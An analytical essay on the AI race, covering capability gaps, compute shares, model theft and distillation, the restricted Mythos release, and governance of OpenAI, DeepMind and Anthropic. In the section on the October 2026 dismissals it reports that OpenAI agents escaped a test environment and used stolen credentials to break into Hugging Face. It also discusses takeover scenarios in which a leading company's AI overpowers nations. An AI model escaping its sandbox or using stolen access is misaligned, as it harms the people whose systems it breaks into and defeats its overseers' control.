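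Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by about four months on average since January 2026. On hacking and other cyber tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) measured a gap of four to seven months this summer, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed most like a Claude model 4.3 months older on 70 tests of narrow skills, but was further behind on long simulated attacks.

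Other estimates for particular models include CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and one by Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. All the gaps in this table look backward:

| Date (2026) | Follower | Source and measure | Months behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own choice of tests | About 2 |
| May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five subject areas | About 8 |
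| July | GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall ability | About 6 |
| July | GLM-5.2 | AISI, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 |
| July | Kimi K3 | scaling01, Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| July | Kimi K3 | scaling01, Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| October | GLM-5.3 | Barry, Epoch's cyber index | 6 to 7 |
| December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka, Artificial Analysis Progress Index | About 3 |
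| December | Amazon Ergo (American) | Raschka, Artificial Analysis Progress Index | About 6 |

The choice of tests explains much of the spread. Developers can train for popular public tests but not for private ones. CAISI also fixed its list of tests in advance, so it couldn't favour those that gave a particular result. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from a commercial testing company, gives 58% of its weight to coding and agent tasks, according to scaling01. Such tasks are better for predicting everyday usefulness than for measuring general ability.

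Trends over time have a similar problem. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging every generation of models by one fixed set of tests, because each test suits the models of its time. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, shows that a single trend can mislead. In June he extended a trend line through the Intelligence Index and calculated that the gap between open and closed models would reach zero on 3 December 2026. He doubted the result because the average gap over 18 tests had stayed just under five months. Raschka published his comparison on 3 December and found the gap of 93 days.

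For dangerous abilities, we should give the most weight to private tests and long tasks, which suggest a lead of six to eight months. That lead may have shrunk since, because Kimi K3.1 Pro is newer than any model in those tests. But the lead may also be larger in real work. When Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own office, the closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as data analysis, and the open-weight models struggled even with those. scaling01 adds that American companies test more thoroughly for safety before a release, which might hide another month of their lead.

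Forecasts differ too. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that China's lag could grow to nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on copying. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, thinks China has the advantage in numbers, with dozens of strong developers to America's three at the frontier. A careful leader would have to stay ahead of all of them, including companies that few people have heard of yet.

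### Who has the chips

America's lead in compute is much larger than its lead in models. In May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's performance in AI chip clusters and China about 15%, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*. Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) likewise puts the two countries' combined share of the computing power behind frontier AI at about 90%. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control most of the world's AI compute. Google trains its own frontier models on some of its compute, while Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of theirs.

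China's shortage seems to be getting worse. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, describes the shortage as large and growing. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) reports that officials from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu (now Z.ai) saw only a slim chance of catching up, and blamed American limits on chip exports. One analyst suggested that they were lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia chips, which may have given them a reason to sound gloomy.

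Yet followers need far less compute than leaders to reach the same level. Epoch AI's rough estimates imply that OpenAI used about 11 times as much compute to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. Less than six months after GPT-5, Kimi K2.5 came within two points of it on the index. xAI used perhaps 86 times as much compute as Moonshot to train Grok 4, which scored slightly lower than Kimi K2.5. Catching up is easier partly because the leader has already shown which directions work.

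Chips also limit how many copies of a finished model can run. With the 2025 shares, American developers could run about five times as many copies of the same model as Chinese developers. But Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of staying at the leading edge grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a careful developer would need between 8 and 43 times as much money after three years to keep the same position.

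### How AI research could stretch a lead

So far, a three-month lead has meant a modestly better model. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues that this could change. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for about two years. Suppose one of them is still a few months ahead when AI becomes as good as people at AI research. Its AI would then build better AI, which would do the research even faster. By the time its rivals reach the same point, the leader may have a system so far beyond theirs that neither they nor ordinary institutions could defend themselves against it. Governments might then depend on the leader's AI for protection, or the company might keep the system to itself and use it to design weapons.

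The arithmetic is simple. If ability doubles every T months, a lead of L months is a factor of

2^(L/T).

| Ability doubles every | Three-month lead | Six-month lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 8 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times |

Recent progress fits the middle rows. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a doubling time of eight months in some areas, and scaling01 gives about four months for the length of software tasks models can complete. "Ability" has no natural unit, so eight times the ability might mean handling tasks eight times as long or doing research eight times as fast, and these aren't equally dangerous.

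The factor of eight would take three months to appear. If ability doubles yearly until a company's AI can take over its research, and monthly after that, then a leader that has just reached this point is only 1.2 times as capable as a rival three months behind. The leader's ability then doubles every month, so it is eight times as capable as the rival when the rival reaches the same point three months later.

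This larger lead in ability gives a careful developer no extra time. If it stops at the threshold to check that its AI is safe, the rival still arrives three months later. It could get more help from its AI with safety research during those months, provided that it could trust the results. If it instead spends the three months building an overwhelming lead, it does so with a system it hasn't checked. Cotra also sees a problem with keeping several companies level, which would limit the leader's power but leave all of them less time for alignment.

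A follower could also shrink the factor by speeding up early. It might buy access to the leader's AI, or steal it, and use it for its own research. If experiments still need scarce chips and weeks of computing time, ability may never double every month.

### Evidence that research is speeding up

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If that 26% took no time and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. At 90%, it would go ten times as fast. This calculation leaves out research that nobody would have attempted without AI, but it shows how much the last few tasks that need people can limit the speed of research.

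Choosing experiments was supposed to be one of those tasks. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended AI research problems. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, and a separate coding agent ran them. Compared with the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 human experts, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At this rate, a company with a three-month lead would be about twice as efficient as its rival in this part of research.

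The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts sharply in November 2026. All the forecasters in its update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, now expects fully self-improving AI in 2027 rather than 2028. It also quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose friend at Anthropic expects, based on inside information, that AI will beat people at AI research within nine months. Patel thinks such evidence should be public, and he is right that rivals and governments can't judge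 a developer's lead without it.

In Epoch AI's office test, the best models fell short on work that needed broad judgement, including designing informative experiments. This seems to contradict *TasteVal*, but *TasteVal* measured how efficiently a model chose experiments, while Epoch AI asked for finished work that met its usual standards on a single attempt.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that capabilities will keep improving quickly and take automated AI research seriously. But they expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on capabilities. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, a company with a far better model would still need years to turn it into factories, weapons or political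 influence, and its rivals would have time to catch up.

This reply applies more to what a leader can do in the world than to the lead itself. An AI company can reorganise its own research much faster than a hospital or an army can change. So a leader could pull far ahead inside its own data centres while little changed outside, and outsiders might not notice until it used what it had built. Cotra's scenario is stronger for software than for work that needs physical production or other people's cooperation.

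### How a lead leaks away

Theft is the fastest way to lose a lead, because finished weights are easy to copy. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research institute RAND, describes five levels of security. A developer at level one can keep out amateurs, and one at level three can stop criminal gangs and many insiders. Only level five would stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. Developers have claimed much less. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop most non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable states. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's levels and recommends higher ones for models with more dangerous abilities.

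A stolen model wouldn't make China's position equal to America's, because China has fewer chips and could run fewer copies. But those copies would be enough for many dangerous purposes and to start automating research.

Insiders can take more than a model's weights. According to Hashim and Irwin, OpenAI discovered an alleged spy in October 2026, and the FBI then arrested the suspect. The allegation may not hold up in court, but people inside a company can learn which training methods work and which ideas failed, and that may save a rival months. They can also legally take much of this knowledge to a new employer, and no security level would fully prevent that.

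A follower can also learn from a stronger model without stealing it. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the stronger model's outputs, or uses the stronger model to judge its own model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have set up a joint effort against the practice. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) gives a Chinese view, that distillation is a widely accepted technique and the American accusations are political.

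Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation helps. scaling01 notes that Chinese models' scores have risen faster than American models' since about August to October 2025, despite America's advantages in chips and talent. But he lists other explanations too, including training aimed at popular tests and luck. Distillation can bring a follower close to a leader, but is less useful for overtaking it. A leader can make distillation harder by restricting access to its best model, but it would then earn less revenue and fewer outsiders could inspect the model.

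Developers also give leads away deliberately by publishing a model's weights. AISI calls the growing cyber abilities of open-weight models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse." Supporters reply that openness helps defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when an OpenAI system broke into its computers. A critic in the same article answers that attackers change tactics faster than a hospital can. This seems the more important point when an attack only needs to succeed once.

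Open release also limits what a careful leader can achieve alone. Even if the leader never lost control of its own model, anyone with enough chips could soon run an open model with similar abilities and without the leader's safeguards. The open-weight gap is therefore roughly how long the rest of society has to prepare.

### What restricting Claude Mythos achieved

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview is the best recent example of a developer trying to use such a gap. Because the model could find and exploit software flaws on its own, Anthropic gave access only to chosen organisations in April 2026. Under its Project Glasswing, companies such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase could use Mythos to find weaknesses in important software before attackers had a similar model.

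Mythos was ahead in some respects. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, CAISI scored Mythos at 57%, GPT-5.5 at 41% and GLM-5.2 at 21%. But its lead over other closed models was narrow and brief. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after the Mythos launch, and it scored higher than Mythos on another of CAISI's cyber tests. The public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards, so its release didn't give every attacker the same power. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, nine weeks after launching Mythos. scaling01 thinks Fable 5 is probably a smaller model trained from Mythos, with extra safety training and almost the same ability.

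Open-weight models took longer. In June, Andrew Strait of AISI expected them to match Mythos's cyber abilities within months, MLex reported. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was still well short in July. It never achieved the most serious kind of attack in 41 attempts, while the best closed models achieved it 20 times on average. But it completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten tries, which only four public models, all closed, had done before. By October, GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index, close to GPT-5.5's 162 and Mythos's 165.

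So the restriction gave selected defenders a head start of about two weeks over a comparable public model, and about half a year over open-weight models that came close. It also made distillation harder while it lasted. How much the defenders gained depends on how fast they could fix the flaws Mythos found, and Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that AI finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

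The restriction did nothing to stop rivals from building similar models. It also left a private company to choose whose software to protect first. Smaller firms and foreign governments without access had to wait, however important their systems were. Anthropic may have chosen well, but a less careful company could have used the same exclusive access to its own advantage. Anthropic's control also had limits. In June, the US government used export controls to force the company's newest models off the market for a time.

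### Measurements to watch

A shrinking lead would show up first in how far behind each new model is on its release day, because that figure leaves out the gap's growth between releases. By Raschka's measure, three Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, were 130, 95 and 64 days behind at release. But Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind in 2024, so open-weight models haven't closed in steadily. The evidence would be much stronger if private tests showed the same fall over several releases.

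Recording when each developer's models first manage a fixed, difficult task would also help. The most serious attacks on ExploitBench are a good candidate, because in July the best closed models achieved them in about half their attempts and Kimi K3 in none. The date when an open-weight model first does the same will give an actual forward-looking gap, without any forecast.

A company's lead could also grow without showing in public scores. If its AI led most of its research while its rivals' AI did little, the company could be pulling ahead even if their public models scored the same. Outsiders could detect this if they had comparable figures from all the leading developers on how much of their research AI leads, and the dates when staff first used each new model. For now, outsiders mostly depend on what each company chooses to publish.

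Compute shares change more slowly, and a rise in China's 15% share would be an early sign that Chinese developers could run more copies and larger experiments. None of these measures would reveal a theft until the thief used or released the model. A careful developer that plans to use a three-month lead for safety checks should therefore find out how long its security team would take to notice a theft of the weights.

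## Check whether companies founded to be careful stay that way

A lead makes AI safer only if the company that holds it still wants to use it to take precautions. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are the best test cases, because all three reached the frontier and had founders who worried about the dangers of AI. They are a small sample, and their histories overlap, since OpenAI's founders were reacting to Google's purchase of DeepMind and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. But each company tried to protect its original aims with some legal arrangement, and real conflicts have since tested several of those arrangements.

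### OpenAI and the fear of one ruler

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. That December, Altman, Musk and several researchers announced OpenAI as a nonprofit, so it would have no shareholders to please.

By 2017 the founders doubted that a nonprofit could raise enough money for compute, and they began negotiating over a for-profit company. Musk wanted to control it. Less than two years after helping to found the nonprofit, Ilya Sutskever wrote on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman that the proposed terms could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He reminded Musk of their shared fear that Demis Hassabis, who ran the rival company DeepMind, could create an AI dictatorship, and he asked Altman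 why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk left the board in February 2018.

That spring, OpenAI published a charter promising to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project that came close to AGI before it did. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary controlled by the nonprofit's board, which owed its duty to the mission. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The board also decided when OpenAI had reached AGI, which Microsoft's licence to the company's technology would not cover. On paper, the board had a great deal of power, and most of its members had no financial stake in the business.

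### The board that dismissed Altman

The board used its most important power on 17 November 2023, when four of its six members dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with them. Within three days, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened in a letter to leave. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed the letter. Five days after the dismissal, Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

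Nobody had disputed the board's legal right to dismiss Sam Altman. But OpenAI's value lay in its staff, and its compute came from Microsoft, so the directors risked being left in control of a company with no staff. Many employees also stood to make a lot of money from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion.

The crisis is an imperfect test of whether a nonprofit board can make a company careful. The directors gave the staff almost no evidence for their charge, and a better-prepared board might have kept more people on its side. One director, Helen Toner, said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information for years and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board found that trust had broken down, but found no dispute over product safety and concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.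 Still, a board that tried to stop a profitable release would probably face opposition from the same staff and the same investor.

### What the nonprofit kept in 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business. Former employees and charities objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, examined the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the proposal to end the nonprofit's control, and in October it completed a different restructuring.

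The business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. Investors' profits were no longer capped. The Foundation kept the right to appoint and remove all the company's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee could block a model's release. The attorneys general also obtained a promise that the directors would consider only the mission, not any shareholder's financial interest, when deciding questions of safety and security.

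This is stronger than a promise that OpenAI made only to itself, because public officials who own no shares can try to enforce it. Its weakness was that, when the restructuring took effect, everyone on the Foundation's board except Zico Kolter, the chair of the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. Foundation directors who wanted to punish the company for carelessness would usually have been judging themselves.

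### The dismissals of October 2026

The committee depends on OpenAI's employees for much of what it knows, and a dispute this autumn may have made some of them more reluctant to speak. The dispute began with the break-in at Hugging Face in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 1 October, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, over an alleged leak to an outside safety organisation.

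A week later, the three researchers denied in an open letter that they had mishandled anything. They addressed it to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They wrote that statements about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to work and speak as they had before. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers wrote in the letter that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material, and he believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

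OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. It added that its work requires a high degree of trust, but gave no further details.

Both accounts could be partly right, since a company can have a reasonable rule and enforce it mainly against people who cause it trouble. Outsiders could judge better if the company published the rule and the kind of information involved. Whatever the truth, oversight suffers just as much if researchers now think they could be fired for speaking frankly with an evaluator. The safety committee would keep its legal powers but hear about fewer problems.

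### DeepMind's search for independence

DeepMind had tried to protect itself earlier. Shane Legg, one of its founders, called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" in 2011. When Google bought the company in 2014, the founders obtained an agreement that, according to a 2019 report in *The Economist*'s magazine *1843*, would give an ethics board control of any AGI. Google never disclosed the board's members, and the board seems to have done little. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, until Google ended the talks in 2021. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory.

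DeepMind's founders probably lost most of their bargaining power when they sold the company to Google. After that, Google paid for the compute and salaries, and had little reason to give up control of a research group that was becoming more valuable every year. DeepMind may still be careful, but that now depends on Google's managers and owners.

### Who can decide what at Anthropic

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in January 2021, largely because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety. They had seen nonprofit control at OpenAI and chose to make Anthropic a public benefit corporation instead. In 2023 Anthropic added a Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who designed the trust, describes a special class of shares that lets the trustees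 elect a growing number of directors.

Anthropic rearranged these powers when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October, describes five classes of shares:

| Class | Holders | Votes | Share of profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
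| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

The general vote elects three of the seven directors and decides most other questions put to shareholders. The founders' single share carries 50.1% of that vote, so it wins alone however many other shares Anthropic issues. The founders vote it as a group. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that when all seven take part, any four who agree can decide the vote, and that if no majority agrees, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Each founder could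 give away 98% of their own shares and still have a say. This power is new, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, which reported before the filing that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes and that the aim of granting them was to insulate the leaders from outside shareholders.

The trust elects the other four directors. It has five trustee positions, one of which was vacant at the time of the offering. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the trustees choose their own successors by majority vote for one-year terms, renewable without limit. They must give advance notice to the board's nominating committee. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* attributes her seat to an exemption from the usual Nasdaq rules on independence.

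The board appoints the chief executive, and the executives and staff decide how to train and release Claude. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a release they thought was dangerous, the trustees would have to find out about it, then persuade their four directors to stop it or replace them with people who would. If the chief executive refused to obey, those directors would have to dismiss him, and the whole process could take weeks.

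Vacancies can also undo the majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), noted in early October that one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since May. That left three of the trust's directors and three others, and the company's charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie. So for about five months the trust had the right to elect a majority but did not have one, because it had left a seat empty.

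The trustees in the autumn were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. All have long experience of institutions, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. The trustees could well notice that an executive was lying and still miss that a test for deceptive models was worthless.

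### Who can overrule the trust

AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* said some years ago that Anthropic's stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that the company had not published the terms. loops found no such power in the charter that applied before the offering. That charter required the trust's consent to convert its share into an ordinary one, so he presumed that the stockholders' power lay in the trust agreement, which was still secret in October.

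The filing is clearer. As Mowshowitz reads it, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, but outside investors alone can't. This removes the early critics' main worry, that investors would abolish the trust to protect their profits. But it creates another danger, because the trust is most likely to quarrel with the founders, and the employees would then decide the outcome. They work for the founders, own shares that a long pause might devalue, and often joined because they admire the people in charge. They could overrule the trust by voting with the founders, much as OpenAI's staff overturned their board's decision in 2023 by threatening to leave.

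The employees might also be the best-informed voters. They know far more about Anthropic's models than the trustees do, and some took the job because of the risks of AI. If the founders became reckless and tried to remove the trust, employees could protect it by refusing to vote with them. But they can't use their shares to start an action against the founders.

The founders' share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the group for 90 days. The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover by an outsider hard, and the trust will have the strongest position in the company. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that, until the share lapses, the founders can name successors in a confidential, ranked list. The public may therefore not know who is next in line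 for a vote over one of the world's most capable AI systems.

Investors have other ways to apply pressure. Amazon holds about 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%. Neither has a general vote, but both supply Anthropic with compute. Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it doesn't pay, though he has no evidence that any supplier has used these terms to influence the company. Anthropic has about $900 billion of commitments over many years, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and about $70.7 billion of that is due within a year. The roughly $117 billion it kept from the share sale would cover that year's payments one and a half times, so it could survive a pause of a few months. A pause of several years would probably ruin it, regardless of who held the votes.

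### The end of the pause commitments

Anthropic put its best-known safeguard in a policy rather than in its legal structure. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the company promised to pause training or release if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. The promise did not depend on what other companies did.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitment. Jared Kaplan, one of its seven founders, told *Time* magazine that such promises made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Under the new policy, as *Time* described it, Anthropic would delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The company also promised regular public reports on risk.

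This is close to what the race model predicts. The top companies are now so close that each could honestly deny being clearly ahead, in which case the new condition would never apply. If Anthropic would have broken the old promise anyway, the change made the policy more honest. But people had joined, funded and defended the company partly because of that promise, and its leaders could withdraw it without asking any of them.

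OpenAI had already moved in this direction in April 2025, when it said it might relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

### The final say at five companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have more elaborate controls than their American competitors, where one or two founders usually hold most of the votes. The table gives OpenAI's position under its 2025 restructuring:

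| Company | Who has the final say | Legal protection for a safety mission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The Foundation's board, which appoints and removes the company's directors | Public benefit status, a safety committee that can stop releases, and promises to two attorneys general |
| Anthropic | Seven founders on general votes, and the trust on most board seats, unless founders and employees overrule it | Public benefit status and the trust |
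| Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together hold just over half of the votes in its parent company | None comparable |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, who holds a majority of the votes | None comparable |
| SpaceX/xAI | Elon Musk, who holds most of the votes | None comparable; xAI gave up its public benefit status by May 2024 |

Page and Brin rarely intervene in public, but they could replace the board if they disagreed with Google's managers about pausing an AI project. Page's views therefore still matter, and Yudkowsky has described him as expecting advanced AI to be friendly by default. Musk helped found OpenAI because he feared that one person would control AI, but he now faces fewer formal checks than Altman or Amodei.

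A company's legal structure doesn't settle whether it will be careful, since a founder with total control could accept a loss that other shareholders would refuse. Zuckerberg could stop Meta's AI work tomorrow, and no investor could prevent it. But the structure matters if such a founder turns out to be careless, because at three of the five companies the other shareholders could do very little about it.

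### The case for staying at the frontier

The founders of these companies usually defend them by comparing them with somebody worse, much as MIRI defended its early plan. They add that even if careful people at the frontier don't win the race, they can study the most capable models, show that precautions are affordable, hire researchers who would otherwise work for a less careful company, and speak to governments with some authority.

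Amodei's version relies less on winning. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices spread because they attract staff and customers. Amodei asks people who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that, almost without fail, those companies become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times.

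There is some public evidence for this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published safety frameworks within nine months of Anthropic's first policy, although researchers and governments were also asking for them. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports nine decisions that Amodei says lost Anthropic money or time, including strict biological safeguards that rivals use as a selling point against it, and its part in California's AI safety law, SB 53. Another was delaying the general release of Mythos, which Amodei thinks "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic chose the list itself, but at least the Mythos delay is easy to verify.

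Whether the comparison favours founding such a company depends on how it changes everyone else. Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be R without the company. With it, there is a chance q that it builds advanced AI first, at a risk r, and otherwise a rival does, at a risk R′. The company reduces the overall risk only if

q × r + (1 − q) × R′ < R.

Suppose, for illustration, that the rivals' risk is R = 30%, the company's risk is r = 15%, and the company's chance of winning is q = one third. The company helps as long as its presence doesn't push the rivals' risk above 37.5%. If competition also makes the company less careful, so that r = 25%, the limit falls to 32.5%, and a small increase in the rivals' haste cancels the benefit. If Amodei is right that rivals copy Anthropic's precautions, the rivals' risk with the company present, R′, falls below 30%, and the company helps even if it never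 wins.

### The charge that careful companies speed up the race

Critics think Anthropic puts a lot of pressure on its rivals. The day before Anthropic's shares went on sale, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signers accuse the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including from Nobel laureates and Fields medallists.

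The signers want very different things. Nate Soares of MIRI wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, while Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, founded a movement that wants faster progress. Some signers also have business interests in AI. Thomas Wolf's company, Hugging Face, hosts open models. So the statement is good evidence that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but it gives little support to any particular remedy.

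The Center's specific charges against Anthropic are not equally well supported. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists three from the Center's announcement: Anthropic sells self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, has dropped its commitments to pause, and has lobbied to weaken safety bills. Mowshowitz's reading of the share filing supports the first. He found that the business plan centers on having AI improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. The second charge is documented. The third is more disputed. Anthropic supported SB 53, but its own draft federal bill leaked in October, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the draft stronger than a competing bill in some ways and weaker in others. Anthropic's draft would also have overridden a lot of state law.

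The critics' wider argument has some historical support. Fear of Google led to OpenAI, disagreement with OpenAI led to Anthropic, and Musk started xAI in 2023 after years of criticising OpenAI. Each new company added money, talent and another competitor, which makes the race more dangerous in most of the models described earlier. Anyone who trusts themselves can also argue that somebody worse would build AI if they didn't. This is a version of the unilateralist's curse, because the people most confident in their own carefulness are the most likely to act on it, and they may not be the most careful.

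Anthropic's early history shows how hard the effect is to measure. Anthropic had trained a first version of Claude by spring 2022 but chose not to release it. OpenAI set off the commercial race anyway when it released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic's restraint hardly slowed the field, which suggests that one company's decision made little difference then. Such a decision probably matters more now. In September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as winning the race. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier.

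Amodei's November essay is Anthropic's fullest answer to the charge that it is racing to build AI. He acknowledges "a real tension", because a leading company has more influence but "being ahead also accelerates the field", and he admits to many mistakes. He thinks the record justifies the strategy overall. He considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first and because he believes people can build it safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he writes, it would stop. He proposes laws that would limit the speed of AI development and prevent full self-improvement, and Anthropic has already let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of employees.

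Karpf grants that such concern may be genuine, but objects that a company preparing a huge share sale shouldn't help decide how fast its own industry goes. This seems right about who should make the rules, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic should leave the frontier. If it stopped tomorrow, OpenAI and Google would reach its present level within a few months and, judging by Gan's model, would slow down only partly in response, so little time would be gained. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's presence adds little safety unless it wins or its rivals adopt precautions they would otherwise have skipped. The best evidence in its favor would therefore be other companies following its example by adopting expensive precautions. Good evidence against it would be rivals citing its February retreat when they weaken their own promises.

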